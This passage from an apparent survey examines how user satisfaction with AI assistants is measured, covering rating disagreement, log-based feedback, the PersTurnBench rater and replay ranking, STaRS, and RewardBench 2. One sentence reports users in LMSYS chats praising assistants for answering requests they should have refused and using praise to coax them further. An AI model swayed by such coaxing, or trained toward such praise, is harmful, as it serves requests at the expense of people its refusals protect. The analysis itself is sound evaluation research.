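The same workers gave both sets of ratings and none of them had been looking for a film, so the correlations describe how outsiders form an impression, which may differ from how users do. Siro and colleagues also classed eight of the 40 conversations as subjective because the five workers disagreed so much in their ratings.

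### When users want different things

Averaging ratings makes sense if people agree and their ratings differ only through carelessness, but it can mislead if they want different things. Suppose ten people ask how to descale a kettle, and seven want a one-line answer while three want full instructions. The seven give a short reply a 5 and the three give it a 2, so it averages 4.1. A long reply gets a 3 from the seven and a 5 from the three, so it averages 3.6. A rater trained on these averages will score the short reply higher for everybody. Asking a thousand people instead of ten would make the averages more precise, but the rater would still favor the wrong reply for about 30% of users.

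When three people give a short reply low scores, that single set of ratings can't show whether the scores are mistakes or preferences. A developer needs several ratings from each person to tell the difference. If the same three people keep marking short replies down, their low scores probably reflect a preference.

Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, tried to model such groups separately. They used 1,300 emotional-support conversations between people, in which the person seeking help regularly rated the supporter's messages from 1 to 5. They defined minority users by their ratings alone, as those who gave a 4 or 5 no more than 60% of the time. These users account for 18.6% of the conversations.

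Both groups gave high ratings more often to emotional replies, such as reassurance, than to questions, information and suggestions. The difference was larger in the minority (44% of emotional replies versus 33% of the others) than in the majority (94% versus 91%).

Fu and colleagues trained one model for each group and assigned each user to the model that found their conversations more predictable. On validation data, the F1 on the minority's low ratings rose from 0.29 with a single model to 0.80 with two. But between 56% and 67% of the minority's ratings were low, depending on the kind of reply, so predicting a low rating for every reply to these users would already give an F1 of roughly 0.72 to 0.80.

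Much of the gain may therefore come from learning that a user is hard to please rather than what that user wants. For the majority, who are usually happy, F1 on low ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.08. The model had almost stopped finding the bad replies these users received, and a developer would want to know about those replies.

### When one annotator could defend two ratings

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study cases where a single annotator finds two ratings equally reasonable but has to choose one. If ten annotators all label a reply "satisfied", all ten may have been sure, or all ten may have thought either label was defensible and leaned the same way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can distinguish these cases using forced choices, even if annotators make no errors, unless the options cover every combination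 of ratings an annotator might accept, for example by including "either".

The options raters are given can affect which judge a developer picks. Guerdan and colleagues compared five language models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The original raters' options didn't separate "not toxic" from "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how many people in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic".

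When they assumed 30%, the usual method, which picks the judge that most often matches the majority label, chose Claude Sonnet 3.5. This judge agreed with the human raters on whether to allow a comment 55% of the time, 34% less often than the best judge, which agreed 84% of the time.

However, the usual method picked the best judge when the assumed share of raters who would have accepted both labels was 20% or less. When the assumed share was 0%, one alternative, which compares everything each rater would accept, chose a judge that matched the human decisions 6% of the time, when 61% was possible. I don't think these results show that any one statistic is safer. The right choice depended on the actual share, which the dataset didn't record.

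When more than one rating seems reasonable, researchers can ask annotators to mark every one that does. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options worked as well as three ratings per item with an incomplete set. Those simulations concerned toxicity, but annotators face the same kind of doubt when they guess a user's satisfaction from a polite "okay, thanks."

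### Labels taken from logs

AI developers can avoid annotators by using signals from users, such as thumbs up and down, emoji like the Love Reactions that Meta has collected, or the wording of the next message. Thumbs come straight from the user but are rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. They clicked a thumb on only about 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

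Nam and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judge the sentiment of every message that followed a reply. About 67% of conversations contained such a message. Most scores were neutral. The model labeled about 7% of turns negative and about 1% positive, but these still amounted to more than 13 times as many labels as the thumbs ratings provided.

These labels are harder to compare with users' own ratings, because only 32 turns had both a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a sentiment other than neutral. The two were related (p < 0.01), but the sample is too small to show how closely. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample by hand, and the model matched them 75% of the time overall, 85% on negative messages and 69% on positive ones. It had at first mistaken pasted error messages for anger. Even a correct sentiment label may not reflect the user's view of the assistant, since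 a developer can sound annoyed about a bug the assistant had nothing to do with.

*Viola* (2021), which describes a chatbot built for Alexa, compared sentiment scores from users' speech with their ratings of whole conversations and found no correlation. Using the highest or lowest score, or only the last few turns, didn't help.

People often correct an assistant without changing their tone, so Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked at what the user's next message asked for. They counted the message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something missing. In two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, more than half of users' messages in the later turns of long conversations contained feedback, and little of it was positive.

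This definition covers more than dissatisfaction. It counts a request to label the y-axis of a chart as negative feedback, even though the user may have liked the chart and then thought of an improvement. The definition is also hard to apply automatically. Two people agreed on whether a message contained feedback with a kappa of 0.70, but GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

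Liu and colleagues also trained models on these labels, encouraging replies that users had praised and discouraging those they had criticised. Scores on WildBench, a test of difficult real requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 for a model trained on LMSYS chats but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 for another trained on WildChat. Given these mixed results, such feedback seems more useful for finding replies to inspect than as a direct training label.

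Labelled conversations can also supply the criteria for an LLM judge. Lin and colleagues introduced an early method for this, SPUR, in 2024, and *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) and *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) describe it. A language model reads labelled conversations and, over several rounds of prompting, writes rubrics for telling satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. A judge then checks new conversations against the rubrics. In the version Wang and colleagues tested, the judge lists the criteria that apply, then gives a verdict, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason.

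People can read the criteria and delete a bad one, which they can't do with a reward model's weights. But if the labels come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the criteria describe what matters to the people who click. A judge may also be unable to replace the feedback itself, as *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues.

### Who leaves feedback

Suppose users are dissatisfied with 1,600 of 10,000 turns. They click thumbs down on 2% of those turns and thumbs up on 0.5% of the rest. The log will contain 32 thumbs down and 42 thumbs up, so 43% of the feedback is negative even though users disliked only 16% of the replies. A developer who knew both click rates could correct for this, but to estimate them, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users, including those who never click, whether they were satisfied.

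Correcting the overall share wouldn't correct the mix of failures in the log. If people click thumbs down when code crashes but not when a paragraph is dull, the logged failures are mostly crashes. A rater trained on them will learn to spot crashes but may learn little about dullness, however many clicks the developer collects.

Praise is also subject to selection bias. Liu and colleagues found that the messages that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the assistant for answering requests it should have refused, and in the LMSYS chats many used praise to coax it into going further. A rater trained on this praise would score harmful replies highly.

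Labels based on the user's next message are also unavailable when a user leaves after one reply, whether the user got what they wanted or gave up. Long conversations, which tend to be the ones that go badly, produce more of these labels. In Nam and colleagues' data, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns and neutral ones about four. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* also found that satisfaction declined as conversations got longer.

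Nam and colleagues included only users with more than ten requests, to avoid counting people who were just trying the assistant out. This is reasonable for studying regular users, but it also excludes people who quit early because they disliked the assistant.

### The highest agreement to expect

Inconsistency in users' own ratings limits how well a rater can predict them. If users rated the same replies again a week later and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.8, a rater's expected correlation with either set could be at most the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. Chu and colleagues and the Amazon researchers collected each user's rating only once, so this limit can't be calculated from their data.

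Users' ratings appear somewhat noisy. In *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020), a study of an Alexa chatbot, 15% of users who gave a conversation a 5 still counted as dissatisfied, as did 40% of those who gave it a 4.

Users know things that annotators don't, so a rater could match users' ratings better than annotators do. Chu and colleagues used ratings of individual turns to predict which of two conversations the same user had found satisfying. The predictions were right 86% to 88% of the time with the user's own turn ratings, and 65% to 70% of the time with annotators' turn ratings. Part of that gap arises because the same person rated the turns and the session in one sitting. Still, a rater that uses a user's past ratings, like the one Wang and colleagues built, could reasonably do better than an annotator who has only the transcript.

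A rater that sees only the transcript lacks the same information the annotators lacked. For open-ended conversations, I would treat their 68% agreement on turns as a rough guide to what such a rater can achieve, and Amazon's 0.76 as a guide for simple commands. If such a rater did far better, I would first check whether users' ratings had leaked into its training data or whether nearly all the test turns had the same label.

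When users disagree about a reply, a rater that gives everyone the same verdict can't match all of them, which further limits how closely it can match users' ratings.

When the test labels come from annotators, a rater can score well without matching users' own ratings. Bodigutla and colleagues' best model correlated at about 0.79 with annotators' ratings, which correlated at 0.76 with users' ratings. If the model's errors were uncorrelated with the annotators' errors, its correlation with users' ratings would be about 0.79 × 0.76, or 0.60. If the errors were correlated, the correlation with users' ratings could be anywhere from 0.20 to almost 1. Measuring it requires collecting ratings from some users and testing the model on those.

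## Testing a satisfaction rater against held-out user ratings

PersTurnBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has two stages. They first compared a rater's scores with ratings from the people who had the conversations. They then froze the rater and used it to rank seven newer assistants whose replies no user had rated. How much to trust that ranking depends on how well the rater's scores matched the users' ratings in the first stage.

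### How the rater works

The ratings came from 115 native Chinese speakers, many of them students. The researchers set each planning task but asked participants to follow their own needs and preferences. After each conversation, the participant rated every reply in it. A 3 meant the reply gave some inspiration but too little detail, a 4 meant it was helpful but could be better, and a 5 meant there was no obviously better response.

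*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pool of conversations. The replies came from GPT models, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek V3, chosen at random, and users didn't know which model they were using.

The rater needs a history for each user, so Wang and colleagues withheld ratings by task type. When the rater scores someone's trip planning conversations, it can use that person's ratings of recipe, gift and skill conversations, but none from trips. The 90 users in the test rated about 72 turns each, so the rater typically has around 54 rated turns to use. This design tests whether a person's standards carry over to a new kind of task, but not how well the rater would score conversations from a new user who hasn't rated any yet.

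First, a language model turns the user's profile and rated conversations into a summary called a memory. The memory records the user's average score and how often they gave each score. It also describes, with examples, what separated this user's 3s from their 4s and their 4s from their 5s. Finally, it lists any unusual requirements and the user's preferred format. The prompt forbids remarks that would be true of any user.

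The rater then reads the memory, the profile, the task, the last five messages and the reply. It first decides whether the reply reaches this user's threshold for a 4. A reply that falls short gets a 1, 2 or 3, depending on how serious its faults are. A reply that passes gets a 5 only if it clearly meets the user's key details, format and specific requirements, and otherwise gets a 4.

Suppose a user gave a 3 to gift suggestions without prices and a 5 to suggestions with prices and shops. A trip plan with no budget would probably fail the first check, at the 3/4 threshold, even if most people would be happy with it. Checking this threshold first makes sense because it is the cutoff for dissatisfaction. Qwen3-8B, the small model used for both the memory and the scoring, needed no extra training.

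### Adjusting scores to each user's scale

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting the rater's raw scores to each user's habits. Both work on a block, meaning all of one user's turns in one type of task.

Mean-shift calibration adds the same amount to every raw score in the block, so that the block's average matches the user's past average:

adjusted score = raw score + past average − block average

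It then rounds the result and keeps it between 1 and 5.

The other method, called CDF calibration, matches the whole distribution of the user's past ratings. It ranks the n turns in a block from lowest to highest raw score, then gives the i-th turn the score at the (i − 0.5)/n quantile of those past ratings.

If a user's past ratings are half 4s and half 5s, and a block has raw scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, the past average is 4.5 and the block average is 3.5. Mean-shift therefore adds 1 to each score. For distribution matching, the turns sit at the 12.5th, 37.5th, 62.5th and 87.5th percentiles of the block. The same percentiles of the user's past ratings are 4, 4, 5 and 5.

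| Raw score | After mean-shift | After distribution matching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Mean-shift leaves one turn predicted as dissatisfied, and distribution matching removes that prediction. Distribution matching can never predict dissatisfaction for a user who has never given a rating of 3 or lower, however bad the reply is.

It can also label a turn dissatisfied when the rater scored it above the cutoff. If a quarter of a user's past ratings are 3s and the rest are 5s, raw scores of 4, 5, 5 and 5 become 3, 5, 5 and 5. The lowest-ranked reply now counts as dissatisfied because this user disliked a quarter of past replies.

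Both methods assume the new replies are about as good, for this user, as the old ones. If an assistant became much worse at planning trips, mean-shift would pull its average score back up to the old level. A developer watching for a drop in satisfaction should therefore keep the raw scores. Both methods also need the whole block before they can adjust any score in it, so they don't suit a rater that has to score replies as they arrive.

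### Agreement with the held-out ratings

The main test compared the memory-based rater, using distribution matching, with several simpler methods. One finds a similar turn in the user's own history and repeats the rating the user gave it. Generic judges receive the conversation and the reply but no information about the user. The researchers also trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on labelled turns. Every other language model in the table is Qwen3-8B.

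| Rater | Spearman | Quadratic weighted kappa | F1 on dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based rater | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Lookup of the user's past ratings | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Generic judge, detailed rubric | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Generic judge, a few examples | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| SPUR-style judge | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Judge shown similar past turns | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
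| BERT, ordinal version | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The memory-based rater did best on every measure, but it still misses many dissatisfied turns. Distribution matching makes it flag turns at roughly the rate the user disliked them in the past. If the user still dislikes turns at about that rate, an F1 of 0.37 means it catches 37 of every 100 dissatisfied turns and 63 of every 100 flags are false alarms. Flagging every turn would give an F1 of about 0.27, and only the memory-based rater and the SPUR-style judge clearly beat that.

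Some of the baselines were weak. The test users account for 6,474 of the 8,060 labelled turns, so BERT had at most 1,586 turns from other users to train on. The generic judges all ran on a small model, and a much stronger one might have done better without any memory. The table supports giving a small judge a person's rating history, but it isn't good evidence against trained raters or generic judges in general.

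It's hard to tell whether a kappa of 0.36 is close to the best possible, because the users didn't rate the same replies twice. Predicting the ratings of a panel of outsiders seems much easier than predicting one user's rating. In *GAUGE* (2026), three outside annotators rated 150 conversations between users and task-completing agents. Two LLM judges had Spearman correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with the annotators' ratings, compared with 0.85 between the annotators.

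In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators guessed which of two conversations would satisfy the user more. Their agreement with the LLM judges was low (kappa = 0.34), but their agreement with each other was even lower (kappa = 0.19). Part of that gap came from ties, which annotators chose in 22% of ratings and the judges rarely chose. Both studies used outside annotators, so their agreement figures can't serve as a ceiling for PersTurnBench.

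LLM judges did worse in a test with real users of a research tool. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people as they used a system that infers researchers' interests from papers they pick and writes reports to suit them. The users found 73% of its profiles, suggested actions and reports satisfactory. LLM judges predicting these ratings never did better than always guessing the most common answer. They missed problems such as a profile that overstated the user's expertise.

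Wang and colleagues don't report how often their rater correctly judges whether a user is satisfied with a turn, so a direct comparison with their rater isn't possible. A rater would need to beat the roughly 84% accuracy that comes from always guessing "satisfied".

Simulated users can't replace people as the source of held-out ratings. Wang, Geng and colleagues had language models play the user in the same kinds of task as human users and rate the conversations for detail, practical usefulness and variety. On a scale from 0 to 2, the simulated users averaged at least 1.9 on all three, while people averaged between 1.57 and 1.66. The simulated ratings would therefore provide almost no examples of dissatisfaction to test a rater on.

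### Rating habits or reactions to the reply?

A lookup of each user's past ratings, which does not assess the reply, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.35, only 0.02 below the memory-based rater. Much of that rater's agreement with users may therefore come from capturing how generously each user rates.

A rater's scores can correlate strongly with pooled user ratings without showing which replies each user preferred. For example, suppose one user rates four replies 5, 5, 5 and 4, and another rates four replies 3, 3, 4 and 3. A rater that gives all of the first user's replies a 5 and all of the second user's replies a 3 has a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

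Wang and colleagues also tested versions of their rater on 20 of the users, with 1,594 turns. The first four rows below use Qwen3-8B.

| Version | Spearman | Quadratic weighted kappa | F1 on dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Memory, raw scores | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Memory, mean-shift | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Memory, distribution matching | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
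| GPT-5.4-mini, memory, distribution matching | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Calibration raised the Spearman correlation from 0.30 to about 0.38. Neither method changes the order of replies within a block, except by creating or breaking ties, so the gain must come almost entirely from aligning the scales of users with different rating habits.

The larger jump, from 0.11 to 0.30, came from adding the memory. But the memory contains the user's average score and score distribution as well as notes on their preferences, and the published versions don't separate their effects. A version with only the average and distribution would show how much the notes on preferences add.

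There is some evidence that the rater responds to the replies. Its F1 on dissatisfied turns was 0.37, against 0.24 for lookup, and identifying which turns a user disliked takes more than knowing how strict the user is. However, knowing which users are often dissatisfied also improves F1.

Two calculations would largely settle the question. The first scores a rater that always predicts the user's past average. The second subtracts each user's average from both the labels and the predictions before correlating them, so that only differences between one user's turns count. Wang and colleagues describe the first and give the formula for the second, but don't report results for either. Using a rater to choose between candidate replies would also require evidence that it agrees with users about different replies to the same prompt. These data can't provide that evidence because each user rated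 only one reply per message.

Until someone publishes those figures, the safest interpretation is that the rater predicts a known user's typical scores fairly well but is only modestly good at identifying which replies that user will dislike. Predicting typical scores might be enough to compare users' overall happiness, but a developer trying to improve the assistant needs to know which replies users will dislike.

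Adding memory helped less on a second dataset, URS, which has one satisfaction rating per conversation. Wang and colleagues tested their approach on 584 of these conversations. A plain prompt with no memory had an F1 of 0.52 on dissatisfied conversations, and adding memory raised it only to 0.54. Calibrating the memory version's scores lowered F1 to 0.46 but raised kappa from 0.19 to 0.21. URS has no user profiles or turn-level ratings, so less information was available for the memory.

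How the history is presented to the judge also seems to matter. Putting similar past turns straight into the prompt barely helped, while grouping past turns by score and comparing neighbouring scores worked much better. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a report from a competition on predicting individual annotators' labels, describes a similar result. Choosing a person's past examples by label seemed to help language models match how that person uses a rating scale, though the team did not consider its comparison conclusive.

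The averages may also hide users whose satisfaction the rater predicts poorly. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of model that predict individuals' ratings of text. The models generally did better on people who tended to agree with others, but not significantly better on people who had supplied more ratings. If satisfaction raters behave similarly, personalisation will work least well for people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from it, and collecting more ratings from them may not fix the problem. PersTurnBench's results pool all users, so a developer would need to break them down by user to check.

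### Ranking new assistants by replay

In the replay test, Wang and colleagues took 300 turns from the 90 users and removed the original replies. Each new assistant received the conversation up to the missing reply and wrote its own, which the frozen Qwen3-8B rater scored. Each turn in the test used the original conversation, whatever the new assistant had written earlier. All the assistants therefore faced the same users and requests, and the researchers did not have to recruit people again.

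The replay compares each new raw score with the rater's raw scores on a reference block that the user had already rated. It doesn't use distribution matching as described above, which couldn't rank the assistants because it would give each one roughly the same scores, copied from the user's past ratings.

Suppose the rater gave four reference replies 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the user rated them 4, 4, 5 and 5. A new reply with a raw score of 3 then becomes a 4, and one with a raw score of 4 becomes a 5. An assistant that writes better replies can now get a higher average. But the agreement figures in the main test were calculated with a different adjustment, so they don't directly measure how well the scores used for the ranking match user ratings.

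The satisfaction figures below are averaged first within each user and then across users, so that people with more turns don't count for more.

| Assistant | Predicted satisfaction (95% interval) | Predicted dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.81 (4.74–4.88) | 1.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.80 (4.72–4.87) | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.79 (4.72–4.86) | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.69 (4.60–4.78) | 5.7% |
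| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.64 (4.54–4.73) | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.63 (4.51–4.74) | 6.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.43 (4.30–4.54) | 13.7% |

The top three are practically tied, and the next three are close together. MiniMax M2.7 stands out most, with about 41 predicted dissatisfied turns out of 300, compared with four for Kimi K2.6. These intervals account for the limited number of users and turns, but not for the chance that the rater systematically favours some assistants.

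The dissatisfaction rates are surprisingly low. In the original data, users were dissatisfied with about 16% of turns. If the rater flagged 16 of every 100 turns with an F1 of 0.37, about 10 of those flags would fall on the 84 satisfied turns, a false-alarm rate of 12%. At that rate, the rater would flag 12% of turns even for an assistant that satisfied every user, yet six of the seven rates are well below that. The rater's error rates on the old replies therefore don't carry over to the replay. The different calibration may explain part of this, and the rater may also score the new replies higher whether or not users would like them more.

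A rater that agrees only weakly with people on single replies can still rank models well when its scores are averaged. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared LLM judges with people on 300 samples of assistants' behaviour. Correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 across traits, and agreement improved substantially when scores were averaged for each of the 25 models. The study measured traits such as deference and verbosity, not satisfaction.

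Errors that favour particular assistants are a bigger worry. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between replies from two anonymous assistants. All five judges agreed poorly with individual votes (kappa 0.05 to 0.30). Of the 36 possible pairs among nine assistants, two judges ranked 34 in the same order as the voters, two ranked 30, and one ranked only 21, when guessing would get about 18.

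Collecting more verdicts would not have fixed the worst judge, GPT-6 Luna. Han and Kim checked whether up to 100 verdicts per pair would reliably recover voters' preference on 23 pairs where that preference was clear. With GPT-6 Luna, even 100 verdicts were not enough on 16 of these pairs. Three of the five judges also favoured assistants from their own provider more than voters did, and all five scored Mistral's and Alibaba's assistants lower than voters did.

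A kappa of 0.36 is therefore compatible with either a good or a bad ranking in PersTurnBench. Wang and colleagues could check this with data they already have, because the original replies came from several assistants that users rated without knowing which was which. If the rater ranked those assistants in the same order as the users did, the replay ranking would be more credible. Their results don't include this comparison. Repeating the replay with GPT-5.4-mini as the rater would also be worthwhile, since it agreed better with users, though it could share the first rater's biases.

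Reply length is another possible problem. Wang and colleagues limited new replies to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), while the assistants' replies in the collection that Wang, Geng and colleagues describe averaged about 1,300. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but the limit could have cut some plans short, which would hurt wordy assistants most.

The replay also tested personalisation. Three smaller models received excerpts from the user's earlier conversations before replying, and their average scores fell slightly. For Qwen3-8B, predicted satisfaction dropped from 4.47 to 4.37 or 4.38, depending on how the excerpts were chosen. Wang and colleagues conclude that simply adding old conversations to the prompt isn't enough to personalise a reply. They may be right, but the same result would appear if the rater couldn't recognise a well-personalised reply. Only ratings from the users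 could distinguish between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues present PersTurnBench as a screening step before user studies, not a replacement for them. They warn that the conversations are all in Chinese, students are overrepresented and every task involves planning. The benchmark replaces one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user would adapt over several turns. They also expect past ratings to be the best guide to how a user applies the rating scale when the tasks are from the same family, although their main test takes the past ratings from other families.

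The replay seems useful for picking out an assistant like MiniMax M2.7 for a closer look, but the evidence is too weak to choose between the other six on these scores.

### Predicting satisfaction from behaviour

A rater can also use what people do after reading an answer. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines show above ordinary results. Its rater, STaRS, takes as input the query, the overview and the user's viewing times, clicks on results and next searches. It classifies each action as a good sign, a bad sign or neither, then predicts the user's rating from 1 to 5.

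The same action can mean different things. Someone who opens a search result and reads it for a minute may be looking for something the overview left out, or the overview may have made them curious. STaRS is therefore also given the text of the results the person viewed or clicked.

The larger dataset has 6,589 searches by about 5,400 people, who rated the overview in a pop-up questionnaire. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 80% of the searches and tested it on the rest. No user appeared in both sets. The model's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with users' ratings. The best conventional model using the same kinds of behaviour data reached 0.41. The best LLM judge that saw only the query and the overview reached 0.36, even though it ran on a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

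Most people in this dataset rated only one overview, and STaRS had no rating history for anyone, so the 0.47 correlation can't come from knowing which people rate generously. That knowledge might explain much of the agreement in PersTurnBench. The two correlations come from very different tasks, so the higher one doesn't show that STaRS is the better rater. People who answer pop-up questionnaires may also differ from those who ignore them.

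With DeepSeek-V3.2 and no special training, the method reached a correlation of 0.40 on the search logs. The correlation fell to 0.33 when only the behaviour data was removed and to 0.35 when only the overview's text was removed. On the search logs, at least, a rater could therefore predict satisfaction fairly well without seeing the answer it was rating. In a smaller laboratory study with 31 people, removing the overview's text lowered the correlation much more, from 0.42 to 0.16.

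Because it relies on clicks and follow-up searches, STaRS is suited to monitoring and couldn't score new assistants in a replay test.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also compared the rater's reasons with those users had ticked for their ratings. In one case, a person searched for conference poster layouts, looked at the overview for 42.6 seconds and then searched for a two-column poster and colour scheme. STaRS treated the long viewing time as a sign that the overview was too wordy, a reason the user had ticked. A version with simpler training treated it as a sign that the overview was comprehensive.

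One version of STaRS was rewarded during training for interpreting individual actions correctly. The reference interpretations came from a larger model, and the researchers kept only those from attempts that had predicted the user's actual rating. This version named at least one of the user's reasons in 50.2% of test cases, compared with 40.1% for the version trained without the reward. GPT-5 sorted the rater's explanations into the questionnaire's categories, so some matches may depend on how it sorted them.

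The same check is possible for PersTurnBench, where users picked a reason for every low score. Wang and colleagues looked at the rater's reasons only in a case study and found that it chose "insufficient detail" too often. A developer who relied on those reasons to decide what to fix might make the assistant's replies longer when the problem was that it hadn't done what the user asked.

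## What general reward-model benchmarks measure

Collecting ratings from users, as Wang and colleagues did for PersTurnBench, is slow and expensive. Developers can test a rater much sooner on a public reward-model benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts and replies with the better reply already marked. The rater scores the replies, and its ranking accuracy is the share of prompts on which the marked reply gets the highest score. But the marked reply is usually the correct, safe or on-topic one, and a user might have been happier with another.

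### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (2024), an announcement by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), introduced the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. Until then, developers had mostly tested reward models on held-out human preference data. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, note that accuracy on such data peaks at 60% to 70% because annotators disagree. They wanted pairs of replies with a checkable reason for preferring one, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. The benchmark has 2,985 pairs, and random guessing would score 50%. Some pairs set correct code against buggy code, and others set a chat reply rated 10 against one rated 1.

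In the 2024 paper, the best open model scored 89.0. By June 2026, the top accuracy listed on Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which tracks published results, was 97.8%. A top score that high leaves little room to tell good raters apart.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished messages from real people to chatbots. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one right reply and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

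| Domain | Prompts | Right reply | Wrong replies | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint | Break the constraint | A program, then a manual check |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | Reach a wrong answer | Majority vote among models, then a manual check |
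| Safety | 450 | Declines the request | Carry out the request | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the prompt | Answer a slightly different prompt | The way the replies were produced |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Incorrect answers | A manual check |

For the factuality domain, the researchers collected ordinary replies and also told models to write replies with subtle errors. One wrong reply about cricket describes a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six. GPT-4o sorted the replies into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate reply from each set of four. The researchers threw out the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. People only spot-checked the rest, so an error that both models missed could have ended up in the answer key. A rater built on either model might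 well miss the same error and be scored as correct.

The instruction-following labels are more dependable because a program checks them. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with the constraint that every sentence end with an emoji. All four replies to a prompt come from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar. The researchers also checked that obeying the constraint hadn't made the correct reply worse.

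In the focus domain, the wrong replies can be well written. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong replies instead discuss its effects on the environment and international relations, and public opinion. They answer versions of the prompt that a language model had slightly rewritten. The researchers checked that this method worked but didn't check every item.

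The Ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two tests:

1. Every correct answer must score above every incorrect one.
2. The gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest incorrect one must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers.

Suppose a rater gives "red" 4.0, "green" 3.7 and "brown" 1.0, and only brown is wrong. Red and green differ by 0.3 and brown is 2.7 below green, so the rater passes both tests. A second rater gives the same answers 4.0, 2.0 and 1.5. It passes the first test but fails the second, because red and green differ by 2.0, while green and brown differ by only 0.5. An assistant trained on the second rater's scores would learn to say "red" every time, and would gain much less from learning that brown is wrong.

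The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts.

### Scores on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues' published table has these five raters at the top. All figures are percentages.

| Rater | Overall | Focus | Safety | Ties | Factuality | Math | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
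| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | 82.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 | 97.0 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 84.6 | 71.6 | 48.8 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |

The best rater is a reward model with 8 billion parameters, ahead of LLM judges many times its size. The Focus domain is nearly solved, but precise instruction following is still hard for all five raters. The instruction-following domain has only 160 prompts, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the difference between 54.4 and 48.8 could easily be due to chance.

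These standings are already old. The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025) put Gemini 2.5 Flash among the leaders at the June 2025 launch, but it ranks seventh in the published table. By June 2026, Wizwand listed a best overall accuracy of 92.1%. The tracker seems incomplete, since its best figure for precise instruction following was 57.5%, below the 66.3% that Malik and colleagues had published. Still, a developer shouldn't treat 84% as the most a rater can achieve.

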